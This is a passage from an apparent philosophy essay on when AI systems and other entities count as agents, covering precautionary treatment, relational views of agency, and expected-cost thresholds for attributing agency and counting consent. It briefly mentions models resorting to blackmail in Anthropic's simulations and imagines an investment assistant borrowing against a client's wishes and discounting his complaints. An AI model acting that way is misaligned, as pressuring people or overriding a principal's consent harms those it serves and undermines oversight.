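A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent of a limited kind. They hold that a grain of sand tossed by the current is fundamentally different, even if it moves in a similar pattern. Their criterion is therefore non-extensional in the functional sense. Behaviour is still important evidence, since biologists learn what a larva can do largely by changing its surroundings and watching how it responds.

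### Acting on apparent agency

Another approach is to decide how to treat something that looks like an agent without first settling whether it is one. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that all agents must value their own freedom and well-being, because they need both to act for a purpose, and that consistency then requires them to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson added that if something appears to be an agent but nobody knows whether it is, people should treat it as one unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent.

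The models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulations showed what some philosophers call "ostensible agency", meaning purposive behaviour that responds to context, whatever produces it. The precaution gives people a reason not to dismiss such a model as a mere thing. But it also puts human safety first and would allow people to shut down a dangerous model if no milder measure was enough.

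Danaher describes a similar presumption in work on disability rights. Arstein-Kerslake and Flynn propose that the law should assume that a disabled person acted intentionally when this is unclear, because wrongly denying people's agency is the more dangerous mistake. However, the law already recognises these people as persons, and the proposal concerns only whether a particular act was intentional. Extending the presumption to robots means applying it to things whose status is in question.

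### Agency as a social licence

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is a status people attribute to each other, and to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual. They conclude that researchers should study when people treat something as an agent instead of trying to measure how much agency it has. In one experiment they cite, some participants regarded chatbots as agents and others did not.

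Timaite and Castelle draw on work in linguistic anthropology that describes agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties connected with it. They examined six definitions of AI agents from the 1990s and found that all included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any accountability.

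They warn that companies have an incentive to describe their products as agents, because the public may then blame the product for harm instead of the company. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't require accepting that agency is only an attribution.

The relational view has difficulty explaining how a whole society could be wrong about who is an agent. If agency were only a status that people confer, a society that treated slaves as mere instruments would have made no factual mistake. Its critics could object to the treatment, but they couldn't correctly say that the slaves had been agents all along.

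*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* examines ethical behaviourism alongside ethical relationism, a similar view about moral status. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two relationists whom Danaher discusses, hold that naming an animal or taking it into the home helps to bring it into the moral circle. Danaher replies that a robot that behaved just like a human being should not lack moral status merely because nobody had named it.

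### The costs of getting it wrong

An observer can mistake an agent for a mere thing or a mere thing for an agent. Let p be the probability that a system is an agent, M the cost of treating an agent as a thing, and F the cost of treating a thing as an agent. Treating the system as an agent has the lower expected cost if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose the investment assistant is trying to predict the rival trader. If it mistakes a scheming rival for a program with fixed rules, it falls into a trap and loses $8,000. If it mistakes a program for a schemer, it wastes $2,000 guarding against bluffs. It should therefore guard against bluffs if the probability that the rival is a schemer is above 20%.

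The assistant can also combine the forecasts of both models, as Orseau and colleagues do, and the next trades will show which model predicts better. The assistant needs to know how the rival works only to predict what the rival will do. If a planner and a lookup table would make the same trades in every situation, confusing them does no harm. Behaviour is therefore the right test when the aim is prediction, and evidence about internal structure is useful mainly for predicting behaviour not yet observed.

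Mistakes about consent are harder to detect. If the assistant decides that Ben is not an agent and borrows against his wishes, the mistake will not show up in the firm's profits, and the assistant will discount his complaints. Danaher notes that philosophers who write about uncertain moral status usually prefer including too much to including too little, because they think it is worse to exclude a deserving being. If wrongly excluding an agent is 99 times as bad as wrongly including a non-agent, people should treat something as an agent once the probability that it is one exceeds 1%.

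That ratio may be reasonable for protection against harm, since avoiding needless damage to a robot often takes little effort. It is less reasonable for consent, because giving one party a say can reduce everyone else's. Suppose ten clients vote on whether the firm may borrow, and seven are against. One of the three in favour registers five chatbots as clients, and each discusses the loan intelligently before voting yes. The proposal now passes by eight votes to seven. If counting a chatbot as a client is as bad as ignoring a real one, the threshold rises to 50%. Chatbots are also easy to copy, so someone who gets five past the test can soon get five hundred past it.

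Public impressions would be a poor safeguard against this. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports a survey in which most people gave language models some chance of being conscious. It calls for more precise ways to evaluate AI systems for "robust agency" and to deal with disagreement about the results. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) expects that people will have to decide how to treat AI systems before they know whether the systems are conscious.

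People in that position can require different evidence for different decisions. Consistent agent-like behaviour could be enough to justify protecting a system from needless harm and investigating how it works. Before counting its consent, they could also require evidence that training on human text can't easily produce, such as commitments it keeps even to its disadvantage, or internal reasoning shown to affect what it does. They would have to publish these requirements and let the system's defenders contest the result, to avoid creating another hidden criterion.
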